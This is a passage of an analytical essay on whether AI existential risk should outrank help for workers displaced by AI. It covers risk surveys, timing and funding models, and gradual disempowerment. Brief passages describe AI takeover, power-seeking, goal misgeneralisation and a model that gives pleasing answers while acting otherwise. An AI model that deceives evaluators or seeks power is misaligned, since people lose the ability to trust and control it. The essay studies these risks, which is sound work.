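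Thorstad leaves out the possibility that AI would end the dangerous period, for instance by helping one authority control the other risks. This omission matters a lot for AI, because many people who worry about AGI expect it either to end humanity or to make it much safer. They would still have to show that the safer future is likely and would last. Ten years of life for everyone on Earth is also a huge benefit, so Thorstad's argument weakens the longtermist case much more than Shulman and Thornley's.

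### How likely is the catastrophe?

All these calculations need a probability, and nobody has a reliable one. When 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the median answer was 5 percent and the average was 16.2 percent. The middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The question didn't include a date, so a model like Jones's can't use the answers directly. Kauk also asked 241 language models, and most of their answers were about 10 percent. He thinks they were probably repeating published estimates.

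Estimates vary greatly depending on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50 percent among people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on AI risk and answered a slightly reworded version of the same question. Estimates from prominent individuals fall in between. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio said 20 percent in 2023, and Dario Amodei has said 10 to 25 percent, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Both were talking about a catastrophe, which need not mean extinction.

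*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports the results of a 2022 forecasting tournament in which specialists put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 percent, and superforecasters put it at 1 percent. The specialists put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity at 0.35 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 12 percent by 2100. The superforecasters' figures for the same years were 0.01, 0.73 and 2.13 percent. Both groups put most of the danger after 2050, but they answered before ChatGPT came out, and forecasters have since come to expect AGI much sooner.

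The answers in the survey of AI researchers also depended on wording. The median date for machines outperforming people differed by more than 69 years depending on whether the question was about tasks or whole occupations, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). People whose forecasts change that much with the wording probably don't have precise views about extinction either.

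A newer survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), seems more alarming but uses a much lower bar for catastrophe. It asked 272 experts about harms before the end of 2030. On average, they gave a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities if organisations and governments took no further precautions. "Catastrophic" included more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, so the 21.5 percent is not an estimate of the chance of extinction. The experts also gave inequality and unemployment a more than 10 percent chance of causing harm at that level, even with reasonable precautions. A wave of layoffs could meet the financial threshold, since a million displaced Americans could lose $168 billion in pay.

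The estimates depend on the arguments behind them, and Thorstad doubts one of the main ones. Many researchers expect AI systems to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that this falls well short of showing that AI systems would take over. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few rob banks, because they care about other things too. For a catastrophe to happen, AI systems would have to want power enough to disempower humanity to get it.

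Thorstad accepts that training can give AI the wrong goals. In one experiment, a system learned to collect keys when it was supposed to open chests. But he thinks such examples mostly come from simple systems, and language models understand human values much better. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He also rejects a mathematical argument that most possible goals favour avoiding shutdown. Developers don't pick goals at random, so we can't infer from the number of bad ones how likely training is to produce them.

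Thorstad is right that AI wouldn't necessarily seize power just because power is useful. His example of GPT-4o is much weaker, because a system can produce the answers people want to hear and still act differently. He notes himself that an AI planning to disempower humanity wouldn't announce it. His objection also doesn't cover people using AI to make weapons. It's a reason to lower the risk estimates whether AGI is five years away or fifty, but it's hard to judge by how much.

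A lower estimate of the risk can weaken the case for spending on prevention more than a later date does. In Jones's model, with the full cost included and only present people counted, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4 percent if the catastrophe is ten years away and about 3.9 percent if it is twenty years away. Both thresholds fall between the superforecasters' estimate of 1 percent and the AI researchers' median of 5 percent.

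## If AGI is far off, can work on existential risk wait?

Some of the work can wait. Research on AI systems that nobody can yet describe may achieve more once those systems exist. But most of the preparation for later work has to start early, even if AGI is decades away, because recruiting researchers, building organisations and working out what to study all take years.

### What improves with waiting

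Toby Ord made the case for each side in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He compared planning for a distant risk to being nearsighted, because the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and which precautions would help. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that developers have switched to another kind, or that companies would have done the same research anyway. In 2014, for instance, hardly anyone expected the leading systems of 2026 to be language models. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later.

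Other work is more valuable the earlier it happens. If a whole field is heading in the wrong direction, each year before somebody notices is a year of wasted effort. New skills and better-run organisations help for as long as people use them. Growth matters most. Ord guessed that an hour spent on recruiting could lead to a hundred hours of other people's work, whereas money in the stock market might take two or three decades to double. He thought using labour for growth or for finding a better direction could produce ten times as much value.

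Ord was less sure about work that has to happen in sequence. However many builders there are, they can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper until the ninth is up, and deep research may have stages like that too. But the business examples he knew of involved lead times of a couple of years at most, so he could learn little from them about how early safety research would have to begin.

He also allowed for some early technical research. It can show whether a risk is credible, make the subject respectable to academics and keep supporters interested, since a movement that stays abstract for decades will probably lose its members.

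When Ord wrote in 2014, surveyed experts gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among leading researchers. That put most of the risk 25 to 35 years away, so he wanted people to spend the next decade mainly on direction and growth, and to leave more of the specialist research until afterwards. That decade has passed, and his median estimate for transformative AI is now 2038. Robert Wiblin describes that date as Ord's deadline for alignment, the work of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. By Ord's reasoning, much of the research that could wait in 2014 should be happening now. Someone who still expects AGI in thirty years could follow his 2014 advice unchanged, which means starting to recruit and plan at once.

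### Preparing for an early AGI or a late one

Any sensible forecast allows for both early and late dates, so people working on safety also have to decide which to prepare for. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compared AGI arriving within 20 years with AGI arriving 20 to 70 years from now.

He started from the fact that nobody knows how hard it is to make AGI safe. It might take a hundred researcher-years or a hundred thousand. When the uncertainty is that wide, each doubling of the total work adds roughly the same chance of success. One more researcher-year increases the total by 1 percent if people will do a hundred in all, but by only 0.1 percent if they will do a thousand, so in the second case it adds about a tenth as much to the chance of success.

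Suppose that work today has no effect on how much other people do later. The value of a little extra work is then proportional to

probability × relevance ÷ total resources

Relevance is how well today's work will suit the AI that eventually arrives. Total resources are everything people will have put into the problem by then. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates, and used the median of each to compare early AGI with late AGI:

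0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

They thought an early AGI was only 0.22 times as likely as a late one. But they judged today's work 1.5 times as relevant to an early AGI, and expected people to put ten times as much into preparing for a late one because they would have more time. By these estimates, extra work aimed at an early AGI was about three times as valuable as extra work aimed at a late one.

Cotton-Barratt then tried the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work and the field grows exponentially. If people do 1 percent more today, the total is still 1 percent higher when AGI arrives. Because of the logarithm, that 1 percent is worth the same whether the total has become large or enormous, and so the date of AGI drops out. What matters is how big a percentage one more unit of work amounts to today:

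probability ÷ work done so far

His colleagues' median guess was that people had done three times as much work relevant to a late AGI as to an early one. That makes the comparison

0.22 × 3 = 0.66

so work aimed at a late AGI is about half again as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two results.

The inputs are guesses from 2015. Eight people estimated the probabilities and five estimated each of the other ratios, and they disagreed widely. Their guesses about total resources ranged from 1.4 to 30 times as much for a late AGI. Using the lowest guess for every input changes the 3.3 to 0.12, and using the highest changes it to 153.

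The probabilities have also changed. Ord's round numbers imply about a 54 percent chance of transformative AI within the next 20 years and about a 23 percent chance in the 50 years after that, which makes an early AGI 2.4 times as likely as a late one, up from 0.22 times. If nothing else had changed, both calculations would now favour preparing for an early AGI, by factors of about 35 and 7.

But if safety researchers have spent the last few years preparing mainly for an early AGI, preparation for a late one may now be neglected. Assuming that work attracts more work, an extra hour is better spent preparing for a late AGI if people have done less than about two fifths as much work on that case as on an early one.

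A writer whose median date for AGI is around 2075 makes a similar point in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. If every funder expects AGI within ten years and backs the projects at the top of the same list, a project that would take thirty years to produce results gets no money. That would be a poor way to divide the money even if the funders were right about the most likely date. The writer's example of a slow project is research on enhancing human intelligence, so that smarter people could take on the problem. This is a reason to start now even if AGI is far off, because a thirty-year project has to begin at least thirty years before its results are needed.

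Cotton-Barratt's models only compare one kind of safety work with another. He measured value as the chance of averting an existential catastrophe, so his results can't show whether either kind does more good than helping laid-off workers. They also don't justify waiting. In his models, work aimed at a late AGI is more valuable only if today's work multiplies, which requires people to do that work now.

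### Which dates reward effort most

People who expect AGI soon often say that effort achieves the most if AGI does come soon, because few others will have had time to prepare and a takeover is more likely. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that this reasoning leaves out a lot. It estimates different people's leverage, meaning how much a given effort by them would achieve, if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

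| AI research fully automated by | What they expect | Whose work has the most leverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Very fast change, and no time to train people or set up organisations | People who already know the field and can work on preventing takeover immediately |
| 2035 | A larger field, and perhaps a period when people can hire AI researchers they control | Funders who want to prevent takeover |
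| 2045 | Slower change, with China as likely as the United States to lead | People trying to improve the future in case AI doesn't take over |

They measure the value of preventing a takeover as

reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

An experienced researcher can probably reduce the risk most in the 2027 case, because there would be few such people and no time to train others. Money would be much less useful, since nobody could spend tens of billions of dollars well in so short a time. By 2035 funders would have had years to help organisations grow. Change might also be slow enough by then to leave a long period in which AI could do a human researcher's job under human control. A funder could then pay for thousands of AI researchers without recruiting or training anyone.

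Resources also grow in the meantime. The effective altruism movement has historically grown by 10 to 25 percent a year, which would multiply its resources by roughly two to six between 2027 and 2035. But by then governments and other donors would have had longer to notice the problem, so there might be fewer good opportunities left.

The second factor, the value of the future, also favours 2035. In the 2027 case, very fast change could let a few people seize control of everything. By 2045 China would have a better chance of leading, and the researchers think extreme concentration of power is more likely under Chinese leadership. By their estimates, a future without takeover would be 30 to 50 percent better in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, and 55 to 90 percent better than in the 2045 case. (The 90 falls to about 75 after correcting an error in the appendix, which lists 0.14 as the product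 of one researcher's inputs for 2045 when they multiply to 0.16.) Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in 2035 would therefore do as much good as cutting it by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027.

These numbers are very rough. The researchers call some of them "illegible guesses" and admit that on a different day they might have put 2027 first. They are more confident that people should consider both factors, not just where they can reduce the risk most.

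Choosing which period to plan for means weighing the leverage work would have in each period by the probability that transformative AI arrives then. On Ord's forecast, it is four times as likely to arrive between 2029 and 2038 as before 2029, so planning for the earlier period makes sense only if work has about four times as much leverage there. On the AI Futures Project's earlier dates, the leverage required is much lower.

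Work to improve a future without AI takeover includes making it harder to stage a coup with AI and protecting public debate from AI propaganda. This work is wasted if AI takes over. The researchers expect takeover to be less likely on longer timelines, so they tentatively advise people doing it to plan for 2045.

Even plans for 2045 often involve starting now. Forethought lists several that take a long time to produce results, such as reaching school and university students, supporting junior politicians, and building up AI safety research in China. A 17-year-old who becomes interested in the subject this year might be running a laboratory or a ministry at 36, in 2045, but would be of little help in 2027.

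### Is a later AGI a safer one?

If a late AGI is less dangerous than an early one, that would be another reason to worry less about it. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) weighed the benefits of delay against the harms using Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk builds up for as long as the world stays in some condition, as the risk of nuclear war does while countries keep nuclear weapons. A step risk comes from a single change, such as the creation of superintelligent AI. Delay gives people longer to make that step safe, but it also prolongs their exposure to state risks, which a superintelligence on humanity's side could help remove.

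McAleese guessed that superintelligence would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe if someone had built it in 2022, and that safety research would take about 50 years to bring the risk close to zero. Each year of delay would then lower the risk by about one percentage point. Using Ord's estimates, he calculated that dangers such as asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and natural pandemics add only about 0.003 percentage points of risk a year. On those numbers, a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

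Other new technologies make the comparison closer. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other future inventions come to about 8 percent over the century, nearly as much as his 10 percent for AI. If superintelligence came first, it might help people survive those inventions. Spread evenly, their risk is only 0.08 percentage points a year, but the danger could be concentrated in a few years. McAleese concludes that delaying AI by an extra year would probably still help, but that people shouldn't delay it for hundreds of years, as they could if state risks were the only concern.

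Cheaper computing could also make AGI more dangerous if it arrives late. If chips keep improving while nobody builds superintelligence, many more groups will eventually be able to afford to build it, including small ones with no safety staff. In McAleese's worst case, anybody could build it on a personal computer.

Forethought's researchers think a late AGI would quite likely be safer. They expect slower change, which would give governments more warning and let developers use weaker AI they trust to monitor stronger AI. Their main reason for doubt is that today's systems may be unusually safe. Language models pick up a good understanding of human values by learning from human writing, whereas a later kind of AI might learn by trial and error, like a program that teaches itself a strategy game.

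They are also more worried than McAleese about other catastrophes, such as war and engineered pandemics. As the date of AGI moves from 2027 to 2045, their estimated chance of avoiding these falls by two to three percentage points, or 0.11 to 0.17 points a year. That is many times McAleese's figure for state risks, partly because they count disasters that humanity would survive in a worse condition. It's still well below the one point a year by which he hopes safety research will lower the risk from AI. But he based that one point on two guesses. If research lowers the risk by only a tenth of a point a year, delaying AGI would roughly break even or do harm.

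Delay also helps only if people use the time to reduce the risk, so anyone who argues that a distant AGI will be safe enough to ignore is assuming that somebody will work on it. Suppose AGI is forty years away and the risk today is McAleese's 50 percent. If researchers lower it by one percentage point every year, it will be 10 percent when AGI arrives. If they don't begin for twenty years, it will be 30 percent. They might make up some of the difference because they would know more about the systems by then, but they would have to lower the risk twice as fast to make up all of it.

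In Bostrom's model, the best time to launch superintelligence depends on safety research in the same way. If the risk starts at 50 percent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, waiting 9.4 years is best for people alive today. If safety makes no progress, the best choice in his basic model is to launch immediately, even at a 95 percent risk, because waiting would not make the launch safer and people would keep dying of other causes.

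A single donor might still expect governments and richer philanthropists to deal with the risk in time, and Forethought's researchers agree that this is more likely on longer timelines. That could be a fair reason for the donor to give to something else. But the argument for putting jobs first is about society as a whole, and the donor's reasoning doesn't apply there because society has nobody else to leave the problem to.

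### Spending now or saving for later

Far more money goes to AI safety now than in 2017, when total spending was about $9 million, according to an estimate cited in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion this year, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

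Other funders have been giving more too. The figures in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion or so for 2026. These totals include some grants twice and exclude what AI companies and governments spend on their own safety work. Jones recommends spending 1 percent of American GDP, which is more than 100 times the 2026 total, though his model undercounts the cost.

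At this year's pace, funders give away as much about every two days as they did in all of 2017. That partly supports Ord's view that direct research could wait, since today's funders could cheaply repeat anything a 2017 grant paid for. But they couldn't have spent $1.85 billion sensibly without the researchers and organisations that earlier grants helped create. Some of the growth would have happened anyway once ChatGPT made AI famous, but nobody knows how much.

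Staff are now scarcer than money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, estimates that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in their first year, money that would usually go unspent without them.

Will MacAskill thinks large donors should invest most of their money and save it for the intelligence explosion, a period of extremely fast progress in which AI improves AI. He and his colleague Tom Davidson discuss the idea in *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a Forethought podcast episode. Investments might grow 10 to 100 times by then, and donors could pay AI to do the research instead of having to hire people. MacAskill worries that the plan could fail if giving money well depends on years of practical experience that AI labour can't speed up. He and Davidson also think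 the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

According to *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence*, a reply from August 2026, MacAskill suggested in a draft that a large donor might give away about 5 percent of their budget before the end of 2029. The reply recommends 30 to 50 percent, because many future donors already own shares in AI companies and their money will grow as fast as the large donor's. Someone who gives $1 billion this year might supply half of all the funding. If everyone's investments grow tenfold first, the same donor will have $10 billion to give when others are giving a trillion dollars a year, and will supply about 1 percent. The reply also questions whether it is wise to wait until AI is very powerful and then give it hundreds of billions of dollars to make AI safe.

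The trillion is an illustration, but a lot of new money may well be coming. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, cites an estimate of roughly $370 billion in philanthropic assets, enough for $37 billion to $100 billion a year across all causes. The more of it reaches AI safety, the less any one donor gains by saving. But *We need unhobbled donors* points out that an organisation needs years to earn the trust of politicians and the press, and a late donor can't make up that time with money. Coefficient Giving considers money that organisations receive today worth more than money they receive in two years, and thinks most of its AI work would be worth doing even if AGI is far off.

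MacAskill's plan is also awkward for people who think AGI is decades away. Investments are likely to grow 10 or 100 times only if AI transforms the economy fairly soon. If it doesn't, a donor can expect ordinary returns. Shares in today's leading AI companies could even crash, or newer companies could overtake them.

Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer modelled how fast a donor should spend on different timelines in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022). They treated all the money for AI safety as one fund, with a single manager who tries to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Whatever the manager doesn't spend earns a return. Spending buys research and influence over AI developers, and each extra dollar in a given year buys less than the one before, so it's inefficient to leave everything until the end. This is the average share of the fund that they thought the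 manager should spend each year from 2022 to 2030:

| Median date of AGI | If safety is easy | If it is of medium difficulty | If it is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | About 25% | About 30% | About 35% |
| 2040 | About 18% | About 12% | About 8% |
| 2050 | About 15% | About 10% | 5–6.5% |

A later AGI justifies slower spending, especially if safety is hard. But even with AGI 28 years away, the manager should have been spending at least 5 percent a year, and actual spending was at most 3 percent. The exact rate matters less on long timelines. If AGI comes around 2050 and safety is hard, the best schedule is less than 2 percent better than spending 4 percent of the fund every year. Cook and Corlouer chose most of the inputs themselves, and they say their model handles research by other people poorly, which is a bigger problem on longer timelines.

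The model in an earlier paper, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, gives more support to waiting. Its best policy is to invest everything and spend nothing on research for as long as AGI is very unlikely to arrive within the next decade. Spending then rises to about 3 percent a year once the median date is within a few decades. Under this policy, someone who is nearly certain that AGI won't arrive before 2037 could spend nothing today, but Ord's forecast puts too much probability on the next few years to justify that.

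Saving money for later work on existential risk wouldn't free any of it for displaced workers either. A donor who invests $100 million to spend on AI safety in 2045 has to leave it invested until then. If the donor gives it to a retraining scheme before that, the safety work will need another funder.

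## Are job loss and existential risk the same problem?

Job loss and existential risk overlap mainly if AI makes most people unemployable. When a bookkeeper loses her job to software and has to find another, the risk of human extinction doesn't noticeably rise. But if hardly anyone's work were worth paying for, governments and companies would have much less reason to care what people want, and people might never regain their influence over them. Losing that influence permanently could count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

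### Unemployment as a sign of lost power

In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (2026), Katja Grace makes the boldest claim that the two problems are one. She reduces the argument for extinction to three steps: people will build AI that does everything better than humans, turn it into agents that act independently, and fail to give those agents the right goals. She argues that people will then find it harder to get resources and influence, because more capable agents will be using both for something else.

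An AI could use its advantage to kill everyone, but Grace thinks it could also ruin people by familiar methods. People get what they want by earning wages, investing, making alliances, persuading others and taking part in politics. An AI that beats them at every job would probably beat them at the rest too, so unemployment would be only the most visible of their losses. Grace finds it implausible that people could be unemployable and still do well at political strategy. If they lost only their jobs, the upheaval would be enormous, but humanity would probably survive.

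Grace thinks unemployment and extinction often go together. She compares asking which is more worrying to asking whether drivers wear seatbelts to avoid going through the windscreen or to avoid dying. But she says unemployment could come without extinction if people built AI that cared about them in the right way, and the reverse could happen if a very competent AI decided to kill everyone.

Her argument is about AI that can do everything better than people. It doesn't apply to weaker AI that takes over call centres or bookkeeping, which is closer to the job loss the White House economists had in mind in 2016. Her argument also depends on the third step. If AI faithfully serves its owners, people without jobs lose power to those owners, so some humans remain in charge.

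### Living off what you own

People who see unemployment as the main danger from AI argue that societies look after people largely because people produce things. As long as human work is worth something, even a selfish AI has a reason to keep people alive, so that it can trade with them or, at worst, enslave them. It loses that reason once their work is worthless.

But people can also live off what they own, as many retired people do. Suppose a family owns a farm, and a company starts selling cheap robots that farm far better than the family can. Nobody will hire them as farmhands any more, but they can buy a robot and produce more from their land than before. They go hungry only if somebody takes the land, and then their problem is theft or conquest. We wouldn't call a war an unemployment problem because the invaders could have bought what they seized. On this view, AI threatens humanity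 when it is able and willing to take things by force, whether or not people have jobs.

I think this is right about extinction, but it is little comfort to people who own almost nothing. Someone who rents a flat and has no shares has no property where the robot could work. Even a landowner is safe only as long as courts and police enforce the law. If AI does much of the enforcement, the landowner keeps the land only if the AI obeys the law too, so property is secure only if engineers have already solved a large part of the alignment problem.

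### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI seizing power. They say economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because neither can function without people. Workers receive about 60 percent of American GDP and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of it, so companies have to attract human workers and please human customers. Kulveit and colleagues think the influence people get from being needed is easy to underestimate, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

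AI would weaken it first at work. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* imagines the head of a hammer company who has known the workers' families for years but replaces all the workers with robots after a competitor does. A company that kept its staff would lose customers to cheaper rivals. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make employers even more likely to switch to AI. As wages shrank, workers would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what workers need.

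Governments would also need people less. They now rely on citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, which has given rulers a reason to educate people and extend their rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse orders. A government that taxed AI companies and used machines for security would depend on citizens for very little, and AI surveillance might let it stop protests before they began. Kulveit told CBS News that states that don't need their citizens are less likely to be democratic, and compared them to today's oil states.

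The comparison with oil states is useful but easy to overstate. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) also uses it, and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, which have spent much of their oil money on their citizens. But Saudis lack a vote that could change their government. Norway was already a stable democracy when oil companies made their first big find there in 1969, and it still is one. So people can be comfortable without having power, and strong institutions may survive if they are in place before the money arrives.

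When people lose influence in one area, it becomes harder for them to keep it in others. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, and so win laws and public attitudes that favour more AI. Culture might also become more harmful. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep one going however much it hurt people.

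Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people may get richer while their share of the economy shrinks. Suppose people control all income at first, and the economy then grows by 20 percent a year for thirty years while the income they control grows by 5 percent a year. Their income more than quadruples, but their share of all income falls below 2 percent. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. If land prices in the example rose as fast as the economy, people could afford less than a fiftieth as much land as before.

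Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz therefore calls it a "Phase 2" problem, which people face only if they first solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse.

### Who would lose power?

Tom Davidson, MacAskill's colleague, doubts that everyone would lose power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that if wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems did earn wages, competition among a growing number of copies might push their pay down to what it costs to run them, and governments could tax anything above that. Davidson accepts that most citizens could lose their influence, but expects it to pass to a small group of owners, executives and officials. He guesses that a future in which developers solve alignment but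 all humans still lose power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Only a few dozen people might run the leading governments and AI companies, and they could have truthful AI advisers to warn them. Davidson finds it hard to see why they would keep competing until they had lost everything. He also thinks that giving decisions to aligned AI could be good, since human leaders are often selfish and incompetent.

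Leaders can keep formal power without real control, though. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how the government spends it. AI systems that served a government as an institution might similarly leave its human leaders with little to do but sign documents. But English kings noticed that they were losing power. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. If that history is a guide, today's leaders would resist.

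Davidson's objection affects which remedy to choose more than what ordinary people stand to lose. To someone with no job and no effective vote, permanent rule by fifty people might be little better than rule by machines, and it could also count as an existential catastrophe. But preventing it would require limits on what those people can own and control, as well as on what AI can do.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse, and underestimate how strongly people would resist. People decide whether to use what new technology makes possible. Expectations alone can also cause upheaval, as when a false rumour brings down a healthy bank. Serious conflict over AI could therefore break out before AI can replace most workers, and could slow or reverse AI's spread. Kulveit and colleagues do consider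 resistance, but mostly to explain why it might fail.

People who lose their jobs may find it hard to organise. The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* observes that earlier concentrations of wealth led to large labour movements, whereas AI may eliminate jobs before the people in them see themselves as a group. They could still vote, and *How to Count AIs* (2026) relies on people's power to elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues fear that elections could continue while politicians depended on AI to write and explain the laws. Voters probably have the most influence while governments still need them as workers and taxpayers, which is a reason to act before that changes.

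### How a jobs crisis could raise other risks

Job loss could add to existential risk even if people kept their political power. An existential risk factor is something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or harder to respond to, without being one itself. A war between great powers is the usual example, because it might lead them to use nuclear or biological weapons. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that AI can be a risk factor long before AGI. A race to build better AI could bring countries closer to war and discourage safety precautions. Large technology companies can also resist regulation. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country.

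Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, warn that mass unemployment could destabilise economies and cause political upheaval. They class this as a catastrophic risk, not an existential one, because humanity could eventually recover. But a government dealing with riots might neglect pandemic defences or the regulation of AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a more direct path to catastrophe, in which displaced people can't afford to survive, and recommends meeting their basic needs as part of the response.

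Helping workers would lower existential risk in this way by roughly

fall in the chance of a jobs crisis × extra existential risk from a crisis

Suppose, for illustration, that better support cuts the chance of a severe jobs crisis from 30 to 25 percent, and that such a crisis would raise the chance of an existential catastrophe from 5 to 6 percent. The support would then lower existential risk by 0.05 percentage points, which would be a substantial bonus. But a jobs crisis could even reduce existential risk, because angry voters might force governments to slow AI down, giving safety researchers more time.

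### Policies that serve both aims

Few policies help much with every kind of harm:

| Policy | Displacement | Mass unemployment and lost influence | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining and wage insurance | Can help | Little use without jobs to move into | No direct effect |
| Basic income | Helps | Replaces income, but leaves people dependent on the state | No direct effect |
| Shares in AI and robots for everyone | Helps a little | Provides income and perhaps some control | No direct effect |
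| Human control of courts, police and armies | Little effect | Helps people keep political power | May make takeover harder |
| Technical alignment | Little effect | Necessary, but not enough | Helps most |

Retraining is the clearest example of a policy that serves only one aim. It can help a displaced bookkeeper find other work, but it can't give her political influence if employers no longer need people. The New Republic dismisses retraining and compensation as a temporary salve and argues that displaced workers should own part of the capital that replaces them. This undervalues retraining, which is useful while there are still jobs to train for.

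A basic income would keep people fed, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it could make them depend even more on the state. A government that once needed its citizens' taxes would now be paying their living costs, and could threaten to stop. Shares would give people a legal claim to income, although a government could confiscate them. Ownership may also protect people less than they expect when the economy is changing quickly. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocrats, who started out rich but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution.

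So income policies serve both aims only if people also keep enough political power to defend them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems can own, and developing AI delegates that represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because a country that gives up some of AI's economic benefits could fall behind others that don't. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile for people choosing careers, also describes the problem as potentially very important but its solutions as unclear.

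*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes taxing the use of AI, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. It recommends passing the tax before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. The tax would help offset the fall in revenue from taxes on wages, but it would protect people's influence only if they kept control over how the government spent the money.

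Technical alignment mainly prevents takeover. It also supports the other policies, since shares and voting rights are worth little if the AI enforcing the law can't be trusted. But an AI that perfectly obeys its owner could help that owner take power from everyone else. Alignment doesn't settle whose instructions AI should follow, which is a political question.

### What changes if AGI is far off

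If AGI is forty years away, people could slowly lose influence over the decades before it arrives. Officials might get used to letting AI draft laws, companies might leave investment decisions to it, and a generation might grow up without learning skills that AI already has. Gradual disempowerment could then make up a larger share of existential risk than it would if AGI arrived in three years and a sudden takeover were the main worry.

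This weakens the second premise, that existential risk comes only with AGI, but doesn't refute it. The main mechanism requires AI that can replace most workers, soldiers and officials. If workers' share of national income fell from 60 to 50 percent, governments would still need them as taxpayers. Much of the danger would probably come close to AGI or after it, even if earlier habits made people less able to respond.

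The process could also be quick once it began. Mowshowitz notes that it is "gradual" only compared with a sudden takeover and may take just a few years. In an extreme forecast that Kulveit and colleagues quote, the AI researcher Andrew Critch gave a 40 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI between 2030 and 2040, with the last humans dying in the following decade.

Davidson thinks a slow problem can wait because people could watch it develop, understand it better and use AI to help solve it, whereas a takeover or a coup might leave no time to respond. A long timeline strengthens his argument by giving people more chances to correct mistakes. But gradual disempowerment means people lose the ability to correct them, so waiting is safe only if people notice the problem while they still have enough power to act.

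For someone who expects AGI to be a long way off, this makes the choice between addressing job loss and existential risk less stark. Work on taxes, ownership and political rights could serve both aims, and there would be time to do it carefully. That work would differ from paying for retraining, so concern about gradual disempowerment doesn't justify moving money from AI safety to ordinary help for displaced workers.

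Measuring the problem would be an inexpensive first step. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking workers' share of national income, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how complex laws have become. Workers' share of American GDP has stayed near 60 percent for more than a century, so a large and lasting fall would be a clear warning. Governments would also need to know who was getting the income instead, because the right response would depend on whether it was going to a few rich owners or to a growing number of independent AI systems.

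## Does attention to one problem come at the other's expense?

Nobody has shown that warnings about existential risk make people care less about job loss, and most of the money for the two problems comes from separate budgets. The fifth premise, that both problems draw on the same money, people and political attention, holds mainly for legislators' time, news coverage and grants from a few foundations.

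### Who thinks existential risk is a distraction

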